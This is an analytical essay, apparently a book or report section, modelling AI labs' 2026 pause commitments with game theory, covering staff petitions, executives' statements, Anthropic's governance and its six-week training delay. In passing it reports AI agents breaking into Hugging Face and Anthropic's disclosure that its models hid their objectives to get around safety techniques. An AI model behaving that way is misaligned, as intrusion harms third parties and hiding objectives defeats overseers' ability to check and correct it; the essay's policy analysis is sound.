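In the game, prestige worth 2 has the same effect as money worth 2, but inside a laboratory their effects may differ because different people receive them. In the version where investors and staff divide laboratory A's payoffs, the staff get 2 from a mutual pause and only 1 from cheating on it, so they want to keep it at any discount factor. If they also get a prize of 2 for each famous result, cheating gives them 3 and a race gives them 1.5, so they will keep the pause only if their discount factor is at least (3−2)/(3−1.5), or about 0.67. At 0.6, the staff, who previously supported the pause, join the investors in wanting to end it.

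Investors could not easily compensate those researchers for losing priority, either, because a bonus can replace lost income but not the credit for being first. A mutual pause would at least preserve the chance to earn that credit. If every laboratory stops, the theorem stays unproved, and each laboratory has the same chance as before of proving it when work resumes.

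## The staff petition and the chief executives' statements, July to September 2026

Researchers who want credit for a discovery have a reason to keep racing, but many of them would like the whole industry to slow down. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of rival laboratories published a petition asking the American government to help make a slowdown possible. By 12 September, the heads of four laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

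Whether any of this makes a pause easier to keep depends partly on what staff can do if their employer breaks its commitment. They can argue or leave, and the economist Albert Hirschman showed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that each option affects how well the other works.

### Why the unhappiest people often go first

Hirschman started from a puzzle about Nigeria's railways, which kept performing badly while lorries took their business, although economists would expect competition to force them to improve. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries first, and they were also the ones who would have complained most effectively. Public money covered the railways' losses, so the railways could ignore these customers' departure.

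Hirschman called leaving an organization "exit" and complaining "voice". Exit is easy for a leading AI researcher because several laboratories compete for the same few people. Easy exit makes voice more powerful, because managers listen to someone they need to keep, but also rarer, because changing jobs is less trouble than a long argument with one's boss. Loyalty, in his sense, is an attachment that keeps people in an organization for a while when they could leave, which gives them time to argue.

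Competition can also make exit useless. If several firms sell equally faulty goods, each loses unhappy customers to the others and gains as many in return, so no firm suffers. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic early in 2026 because it took safety more seriously, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026). He left the industry a few months later. His first move transferred a worried researcher from one laboratory to its rival, which did nothing to slow the two laboratories overall.

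A researcher who fears a catastrophe has a further reason to hesitate before resigning, because leaving the lab would not protect them from it. Hirschman thought people in this position may stay because they expect the organization to behave worse without them. He allowed that having some doubters inside might be useful in a crisis, but he also thought officials in his day kept quiet far too readily.

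### What departures do to the pause game

Suppose that some of laboratory A's staff will leave if it breaks a mutual pause, and that their departure costs it 1 in the period when it cheats. The temptation payoff falls from 5 to 4, and the patience threshold falls from 0.5 to

(4−3)/(4−1) = 1/3.

If the departures reduce the payoff by c instead of 1, the threshold is (2−c)/(4−c). A reduction of 0.5 lowers the threshold only to 0.43, while a reduction of 2 removes the incentive to cheat.

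The threat to resign works only if staff would stay as long as the laboratory kept its promise. If some would resign whatever it did, the laboratory would lose them whether it paused or raced, so their resignation gives it no reason to pause.

Staff can also do harm by objecting to retaliation as well as to cheating. Suppose A's staff would leave over any return to racing, even in answer to a rival that had cheated first. If A resumed, the departures would lower its payoff once, but it would get 1 in every period instead of 0. At a discount factor of 0.6 those gains are worth 2.5, so A would still resume if the departures lowered its payoff by 1, but not if they lowered it by 3. In the second case the staff would hold A to the pause and let its rival race without retaliation.

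Staff who have left can no longer threaten to leave. In the earlier negotiation, A's executives would accept a pause of up to 8 weeks, its staff up to 12 and its investors up to 4. Any two factions could approve a deal, and B wanted at least 6 weeks. If the staff consist of five equal teams with limits of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 weeks, a majority will accept up to 12 weeks. If the most cautious teams leave first, a majority of the remaining staff will accept only a shorter pause.

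| Teams that have left | Longest pause that most remaining staff accept | Possible deal with B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 weeks | 6 to 8 weeks |
| The 20-week team | 8 weeks | 6 to 8 weeks |
| The 20- and 16-week teams | 8 weeks | 6 to 8 weeks |
| The 20-, 16- and 12-week teams | 4 weeks | None |

The early departures do not affect the deal, because the executives would not have gone beyond 8 weeks anyway. When the third team leaves, the executives lose the only faction that would have voted with them for a 6-week pause. The deterrent also weakens. If the remaining staff care less, so that further departures would lower A's payoff by only 0.25, the patience threshold rises from 0.33 back to 0.47.

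### What the petition asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned mainly about AI that automates AI research. It said that capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow the whole field. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

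That evening a GitHub user saved a copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026). It had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Andrew Trask compared slightly later counts with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his results, which were 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. Mowshowitz also noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. These percentages understate support among researchers, since LinkedIn also counts salespeople and lawyers.

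Some of the most senior people in the industry signed, including Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders. Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Simon Willison noted on his blog that the number of signers later reached 1,324, including Sutskever, who now runs his own laboratory.

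Almost a quarter of the first signers withheld their names from the public, which is odd because both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition as companies. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had also helped to shape the wording, according to Axios.

Meta was more obviously divided. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed the petition on the day his chief scientist's name appeared on it. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), he wrote that preaching AI doom and centralising control were the greater danger. To model Meta as a single player, an analyst would have to choose which of the two men's positions to treat as the company's.

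### Asking a government is not binding an employer

In Hirschman's account, members direct voice at the people who run their organization. Here, those leaders signed alongside their staff, and together they addressed the US government. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that none of the signers asked a laboratory to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause"; they wanted to be able to have one later.

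Employees of the same companies had been more demanding five months earlier. In February, more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was negotiating with both of their employers at the time, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), so the signers were pressing their own managers to refuse as well. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had gone further and threatened to leave, but they wanted to bring back a chief executive, not to slow AI development.

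A government could remove the temptation to cheat on a mutual pause by fining a laboratory 2 for every period in which it did not pause. The payoff from cheating would then be 3, no more than the payoff from keeping the pause. Until there is such a fine, the payoffs stay the same. Neither a signature on the petition nor an executive's support for a joint pause shows that a laboratory would keep a voluntary one.

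Some critics thought the laboratories preferred this situation. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* had argued in June that OpenAI's changing positions on regulation gave each audience something to welcome while leaving the company free to carry on. In September Alex Bores, a member of the New York legislature, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and elsewhere that would have required outside audits. The lobbying is stronger evidence than the changing positions, because a company that wants the government to help everyone slow down will need someone to check that they have.

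John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the petition but added that laboratories should start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Doing so would have come closer to a commitment. The Decoder concluded from the comments on the petition's website that the signers did not really agree with one another. Such disagreement is less of a problem when the signers are only asking someone else to act.

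### From Pachocki's essay to Amodei's plan

On Sunday 6 September Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, in which he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had common safety standards. On the same day OpenAI reported how much AI was already speeding up the company's own research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). *OpenAI at odds* (Financial News, 2026) contrasted the scientist's call to slow down with the company's acceleration in its headline. An employee who read both the essay and OpenAI's report would have had trouble telling what the company's policy was.

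Two days later Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither of his former employers was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic did understand, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. The Anthropic staff he described are Hirschman's loyal members, who stay because they expect things to go worse without them. If several laboratories are full of such people, their loyalty keeps the race going.

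Coxon was nevertheless optimistic about agreements among American laboratories, and urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached 100 million people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and kept his job. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

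That week Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might change the pace of its development, perhaps together with several other laboratories, though some of them might not agree. *OpenAI将踩下AI“刹车”？* (金融界, 2026) attributes this account to people who knew what he had said. That Thursday, two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind also voiced their worries publicly.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. His plan had three steps:

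1. Each laboratory would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this was legally difficult and would need government support.
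3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own employees. He said he had seen little use for extra time in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models, he argued, and an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. A unitary model, which treats a laboratory as a single actor, can easily explain this shift as a change in the value of a pause.

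The other three chief executives followed within nine hours, according to the timeline in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk, whose laboratory was by then part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. He accepted that the shift towards safety would mean giving something up, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

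There is little evidence that Coxon was responsible for all this. Amodei gave two other reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do enormous damage. Work on a 3,800-word plan that included a corporate commitment had probably begun before Coxon resigned four days earlier. Congress was also restless, with elections 51 days away, and Berkowitz thought that a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. Staff may have added to the pressure, but it is impossible to say how much.

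Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they were only after favourable regulation. He had an obvious political motive, but he had also identified a weakness in the statements. Apart from Anthropic's promise about evaluators, none of the four men had committed his company to do anything by any date.

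### A lawsuit, more departures and a leak

Six days after the statements, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's laboratory. They claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

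Sacks had complained that the statements were not binding, but the subscribers were now claiming that they bound everybody. Even if the suit fails, it shows how the law could make a mutual pause riskier than a lone one, since a company that stops by itself has agreed to nothing. Suppose the legal risk lowers each laboratory's payoff by 0.5, to 2.5, in every period of a mutual pause. The patience threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If staff departures would also lower a cheat's payoff by 1, the threshold is (4−2.5)/(4−1), or 0.5 again, so a legal risk of that size would cancel the entire reduction in the threshold that the staff's threat had produced.

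Staff continued to leave. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

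If many people took Bengio's advice to leave, the laboratories would lose talent they could not quickly replace, which might slow them for a while. But the people who left would be the cautious ones, as in the table of five teams. They would also be leaving unconditionally, so a laboratory could not win them back by keeping a pause. A joint promise to resign if an employer broke a stated commitment would put more pressure on the employer, and the signers would keep their influence in the meantime. Bengio's advice makes more sense for people who have already concluded that nobody inside will listen to them.

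On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, the option the staff liked least in the earlier voting example. Real staff are more divided than the staff in that example, so an executive who wants to ignore them can find some who agree with him.

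### Would staff enforce a mutual pause?

According to prediction 2, a mutual pause holds if laboratories are patient and can see defection. Staff who would walk out over a broken promise could make up for some missing patience, since they lower the threshold from 0.5 to 1/3. There was no mutual pause in 2026, so the evidence concerns only whether staff could defend one and whether they would want to.

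OpenAI's staff could probably force the company to keep a pause commitment, judging by November 2023, when their threat to quit helped bring Sam Altman back as chief executive. But job offers and an endangered share sale helped unite them then, and neither would accompany a broken pause. Breaking a pause might even raise the value of their shares, and the 330 people at OpenAI who signed the petition on its first day did not threaten to do anything. Still, the resignations of a few senior staff may be enough. A laboratory whose chief scientist resigned over a broken promise would have trouble explaining itself to recruits, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put his views on record.

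Staff pressure would also differ between laboratories. Anthropic employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI employees, and Mowshowitz found no signers at xAI. If departures would lower A's payoff by 1 and leave B's unchanged, A's threshold discount factor is 1/3 but B's is still 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.4, B breaks the pause however strongly A's staff support it.

Staff would also have to agree that their employer had broken its word. A promise to stop a training run is fairly clear, but a promise of "pacing" is not, and Berkowitz doubted that the four companies meant the same thing by "slow". An executive accused of going too fast could reply that this was the agreed pace, and many employees would give him the benefit of the doubt. Amodei's evaluators might help, because outsiders with access to the training process could give staff a definite finding to act on.

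Researchers who leave also need somewhere to go. If A breaks the pause while B keeps it, a worried researcher at A can move to B. Once both are racing again, each laboratory gains as many unhappy researchers from the other as it loses. The threat to leave is therefore strongest against the first laboratory to break the pause, where it is most useful.

### How much people who change jobs give away

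Prediction 5 is that hidden capabilities make pauses less likely. Modellers usually let a laboratory hide its progress for a fixed time, but real laboratories are full of people who have friends at other laboratories and may soon work there. Suppose A resumes training in secret during a mutual pause and nobody outside can detect it. In every period there is a probability q that an insider gives it away, after which B resumes for good. A gets 5 until then and 1 afterwards, and keeping the pause is at least as good when

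δ ≥ 1/(1+q).

If somebody always talks, the threshold is 0.5, as in the original game. It rises to 0.67 when q is 0.5 and to 0.8 when q is 0.25, and no pause can last if nobody ever talks.

Employees said a good deal in 2026, but mostly about how they felt. After the Hugging Face breach, someone told reporters of "real concern internally" among researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Coxon wrote that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private, but he gave no details of any model or training run. The November leak was more useful to a rival because it showed that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain them in tests. But it revealed little about whether either company was currently speeding up.

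Yet a partner in a mutual pause needs to know exactly that. Anthropic's rivals may have heard about its summer training pause through friends before the company announced it, but there is no public record of this. A company can apparently keep a change that affects many engineers out of the press, even if it is hard to hide from its own staff. A secret training run might need far fewer people, which would make it easier to hide.

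Gossip can also make a race worse. The rumours that prompted OpenAI to work on famous mathematical problems were about a rival's strength, not its conduct, and Armstrong and his co-authors found that kind of information dangerous. Staff who change employers also bring methods with them, which shortens any lead a lab could build by cheating. That would make cheating less attractive, but it would also help a lab that was behind catch up during a race.

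So capabilities are less hidden than the models assume, but conduct may be nearly as hidden as they assume. Resignations over safety could make conduct even harder to observe, because people who leave can describe what they saw but not what happens next. If they were also the people most willing to speak up, and their leaving lowers q from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.8. Outside evaluators with lasting access could report on later conduct instead, if they were free to tell rivals what they found.

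## Anthropic's share offering and its training delay, October to December 2026

Anthropic began working with outside evaluators of this kind in the autumn of 2026, as Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its shares started trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Prediction 1 is that no laboratory pauses alone if it would fall behind by doing so, and a company that has just raised that much from investors seems an unlikely exception.

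### One management, several masters

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed managers in this position in a 1986 paper, *Common Agency*. Several parties, called principals, each offer one agent rewards that depend on the results, without first agreeing among themselves. Bernheim and Whinston proved that the combined rewards bring about the agent's action at the lowest possible cost, but that the principals would usually have chosen a different action if they had decided together.

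A second paper that year covers the simpler case in which everyone can see what the agent does and knows what everyone else wants. If each principal's offers reflect exactly how much more one choice is worth to it than another, the agent picks the choice with the highest total value.

In Putnam's model, factions accept or reject a deal. Under common agency, management can overrule an objection if support from others outweighs it. Investors reward management by bidding up the shares, customers by signing contracts, and staff by staying.

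Suppose, as before, that a period in the two-laboratory game lasts a quarter of a year, and that pausing for the whole quarter while B continues lowers A's payoff by 1. A six-week delay then lowers it by 6/13, or about 0.46. The first column of numbers divides this loss between investors and customers, and adds what a safer model is worth to A's staff and founders. Cloud partners lose nothing because A must pay for their computers whether or not it delays.

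| | Value of the delay | If investors have half the influence | If investors also value safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | −0.35 | −0.175 | −0.25 |
| Customers | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Cloud partners | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Founders | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | −0.06 | 0.115 | 0.04 |

Management trains on schedule in the first case and delays training in the other two. An outsider who saw only the delay could not tell whether A had limited its investors' influence or attracted investors who agreed with it.

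*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, a 2017 paper by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, gives a reason to take the last column seriously. Friedman had argued that a company should earn what it can within the law and leave good works to its shareholders, who can give their profits away. Hart and Zingales replied that this works only if shareholders can repair the damage as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Their example was a shop that sells high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings would do better to stop the sales than to spend the profits on gun control. Someone who owns part of an AI laboratory and fears its models is in the same position, since dividends could not recover a stolen model.

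Hart and Zingales also explained why such shareholders may get their way when they vote but not when they sell. Suppose a delay takes $2.5 billion off a company's value, and a shareholder owns one millionth of it. If her vote settled the matter, she would support the delay as long as the added safety was worth more than $2,500 to her. But suppose a bidder who plans to cancel the delay offers everyone a little more than the market price for their shares. Her sale will hardly affect whether the bid succeeds, so she may as well take the money. If all the shareholders reason this way, the bid succeeds even though they all preferred the delay. Hart and Zingales called this amoral drift and proposed that shareholders vote on company policy.

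### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's shareholders can vote but cannot decide the outcome. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, keeps the same arrangement.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
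|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
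| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' single share would outvote all public shareholders combined, including in elections for the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders also own ordinary shares, so they lose money when the company does. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also consider the other people it affects. The company warned that shareholders might struggle to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

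Shareholders can still sell, and investors can decline to buy. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the company's legal form might lead some investors to discount the stock. If so, those who most objected to a safety mission paid less or stayed away, and buyers at the offering had been warned who would be in charge.

The trust is less powerful than its control of the board suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that it would run the company only once enough founders had left. He also thought it looked like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. On that reading, the structure protects the founders' decisions, whether or not those decisions are careful.

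### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page filing on risks. The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they were might therefore decline. It also said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

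The company was much less forthcoming about pauses. Mowshowitz inferred that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would pace its work only if the whole industry did. He thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to give up money for safety. He also thought its core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company told investors in an amendment filed on 2 November that it might meet this threshold imminently. In a further amendment on 10 November, it announced that it had met it. The company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had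 observed in current ones. Anyone who bought shares on 19 November could therefore have read that AI was about to speed up the company's research, and that the company considered this dangerous enough to need extra safeguards.

### The delay of 30 November

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. He gave two main reasons for the delay. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

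*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the central passage, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard than it could meet at the time. He added that no safety or security incident, nor any credible concern that one had happened, had caused the delay. He gave no date for the decision, so it may have come before or after the share offering.

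The rest of the company's research and development went on, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Anthropic did change some of it:

- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might grow.
- It stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. Some launches slipped as a result.
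- It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several of the most senior people in capabilities, were now following them.

The 14-day wait addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors that then build better ones. In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he proposed. It delays the use of a new model where Anthropic expects the largest gains, though not for serving customers, so it may matter more to the race than the six weeks do.

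### A rising share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that Monday to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may have liked the delay, though the rise alone doesn't show that. The anonymous essay *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* had predicted something similar, because refusing the Pentagon's terms earlier in the year seemed to have helped the company more than it hurt it.

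The size of the rise is a reason for doubt. The Associated Press put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, when the shares closed 17 percent above the offer price of $83. That implies roughly 18 billion shares, so the rise of $14.57 on 30 November added about $260 billion. No plausible estimate of what six weeks of pretraining costs or saves is close to that figure.

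The stock was also only in its seventh day of trading and had already fallen below the offer price once, as Fortune reported. By 4 December it stood about 45 percent above that price. With swings this large and so little history, nobody can say what the shares would have done on an ordinary Monday. Investors learned other things at the same time, including the move of senior staff to safety work and Amodei's proposals for regulating the whole industry. Some may have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic felt comfortably ahead.

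A share price also measures what buyers expect to earn. As the example of the bidder shows, shareholders may prefer a less profitable policy and still trade as if they cared only about profit. Only a vote on the delay could have shown what they preferred, and the founders did not need to hold one.

### What six weeks might cost

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.555 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.956 billion in the third, according to Rijo. By the end of September, the company had signed, or was about to sign, purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Rijo said these would run for about two decades.

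| What the figure measures | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue for six weeks | $16.956bn × 42/92 days | $7.7bn |
| Growth that arrives six weeks late, for one quarter | $5.4bn × 6/13 | $2.5bn |
| The same, if the company stays six weeks behind for a year | $2.5bn × 4 | $10bn |
| Six weeks of committed computing | $895.4bn ÷ 20 years × 6/52 | $5.2bn |
| A tenth of that computing | $5.2bn × 0.1 | $0.5bn |

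Customers go on paying for existing models, so the first row is not a loss. The second row assumes that revenue keeps growing by $5.4 billion a quarter, that all of this growth comes from new models, and that Anthropic catches up after three months. If new models account for half the growth, the loss is about $1.2 billion. The loss would begin only when the delayed model would otherwise have gone on sale, probably well into 2027. Anthropic would also lose less profit than revenue, because it would avoid the cost of serving the customers it did not gain.

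The computing rows are another way to value the same loss, so adding them to the revenue rows would count it twice. Anthropic pays for the computers whether or not it trains on them, so it loses whatever they would have produced. The last row assumes that the run would have used a tenth of the company's computing and that those machines now stand idle, but Anthropic can probably find other work for them. It spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. If it could let all of those commitments lapse for six weeks, it would save about $2.3 billion, almost as much as the figure in the second row.

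An estimate of $1 billion to $3 billion in lost revenue therefore seems reasonable if Anthropic catches up quickly, and $10 billion if it doesn't. Mowshowitz calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand even before the offering, so it can easily afford either. The estimate leaves out the possibility that a rival uses the six weeks to take a permanent lead, the loss at issue in the race models.

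### Partners who keep getting paid, customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. The State of AI cites reports that Anthropic also pays SpaceX around $1.25 billion a month for computing, through 2029. At that rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $1.7 billion during a six-week delay, no matter what it did with the machines.

Both companies also own laboratories that compete with Anthropic. Google also reportedly holds about 14 percent of Anthropic's shares, so a delay could cost it money as a shareholder, help it as a competitor and leave it unaffected as a supplier. In common agency terms, Google would have little reason to reward Anthropic for hurrying. The strategic partners who hold Class N shares also have no vote they could use to oppose a delay.

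The contracts matter more in a long pause. Spread evenly over 20 years, the commitments come to about $45 billion a year, though the actual payments may be much less evenly spread. A company that stopped training for a year would still owe the money while its models fell behind and its customers looked for other suppliers. Commitments on this scale give everyone who depends on Anthropic's revenue a reason to keep any pause short. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but it has since withdrawn the pledge that this promise supported.

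Customers have no vote either, but they can leave more easily than anyone. In September, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' talk of slowing down had unsettled some startups. A firm that builds its product on Claude has good reason to worry if its competitors may soon be using a better model. Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could also lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contract protections.

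Rijo reported that about 250 customers had each paid Anthropic more than $10 million over the previous year, so a few hundred purchasing managers have considerable influence over the company, mostly over its growth. By Anthropic's own measure, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and the company would be hurt if they merely stopped increasing their spending. But the hold on general releases is a more immediate problem for these customers than the pretraining delay, because it affects models that Anthropic has already built.

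### Two or three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave the most precise criticism. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used its computer model of AI development to estimate that the pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thought this was slightly too low. The effect is presumably so small because researchers who are waiting for a run to start can still improve their methods and existing models.

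The group expected the waiting period to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the coming acceleration, this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Lifland wants to go much further and halt AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly called the best safety practices that Anthropic offers as an example "woefully inadequate".

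Amodei had anticipated the complaint, writing that six weeks was "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead.

Amodei measures the delay by how much later a training run starts, and Lifland by how much later dangerous AI arrives. If Lifland is right, Anthropic also gives up very little of its lead. The delay was meant to give the company time to protect the weights and improve alignment, and six weeks of work by more than 100 additional people could do that even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later. Nobody outside the company can yet check whether the work has succeeded.

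A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the delay might have been part of a natural cycle, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend its computing on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. The embedded evaluators are better placed to settle the question, since they could compare the plans from before the decision with what happened afterwards.

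### Alone, but not stopped

No rival is known to have delayed its own training to match Anthropic's delay. OpenAI had resumed training in October. Its leaders published their own essay later on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), but they proposed shared limits and did not announce a new halt. A company that acts alone runs little antitrust risk, as Lawfare explained.

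The pause was only partial because most research continued. Together, the measures are closer to pacing than to a pause. Amodei still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

Whether the delay contradicts prediction 1 depends on how far it set Anthropic back. Suppose, as in the discussion of OpenAI's halts, that a serious breach would lower a laboratory's payoff by 2. If a six-week delay is equivalent to six weeks of complete inactivity, it lowers the payoff by 0.46, and a selfish laboratory would accept it only if it reduced the chance of a breach by at least 23 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from six weeks of security work. If the true setback is two and a half days, the payoff falls by about 0.03, and a reduction of 1.4 points is enough. The delay is therefore consistent with the prediction on Lifland's figures but contradicts it on Amodei's, because a laboratory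 interested only in winning would not have accepted so large a setback.

A laboratory with a mission could make that sacrifice even if everyone inside it agreed. The commenter RogerDearnaley suggested that Amodei might give AI an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic finishes first and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Suppose Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, so the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 percent. If a delay raised the 80 percent to 84 percent, it would be worthwhile as long as Anthropic's chance of finishing first stayed above about 42 percent. Stopping for good would reduce the overall chance to 60 percent. A single person with these beliefs would accept a short delay by Anthropic alone, refuse a long one and ask the government to slow everybody down, and Amodei did all three.

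### Did insulation from shareholders matter?

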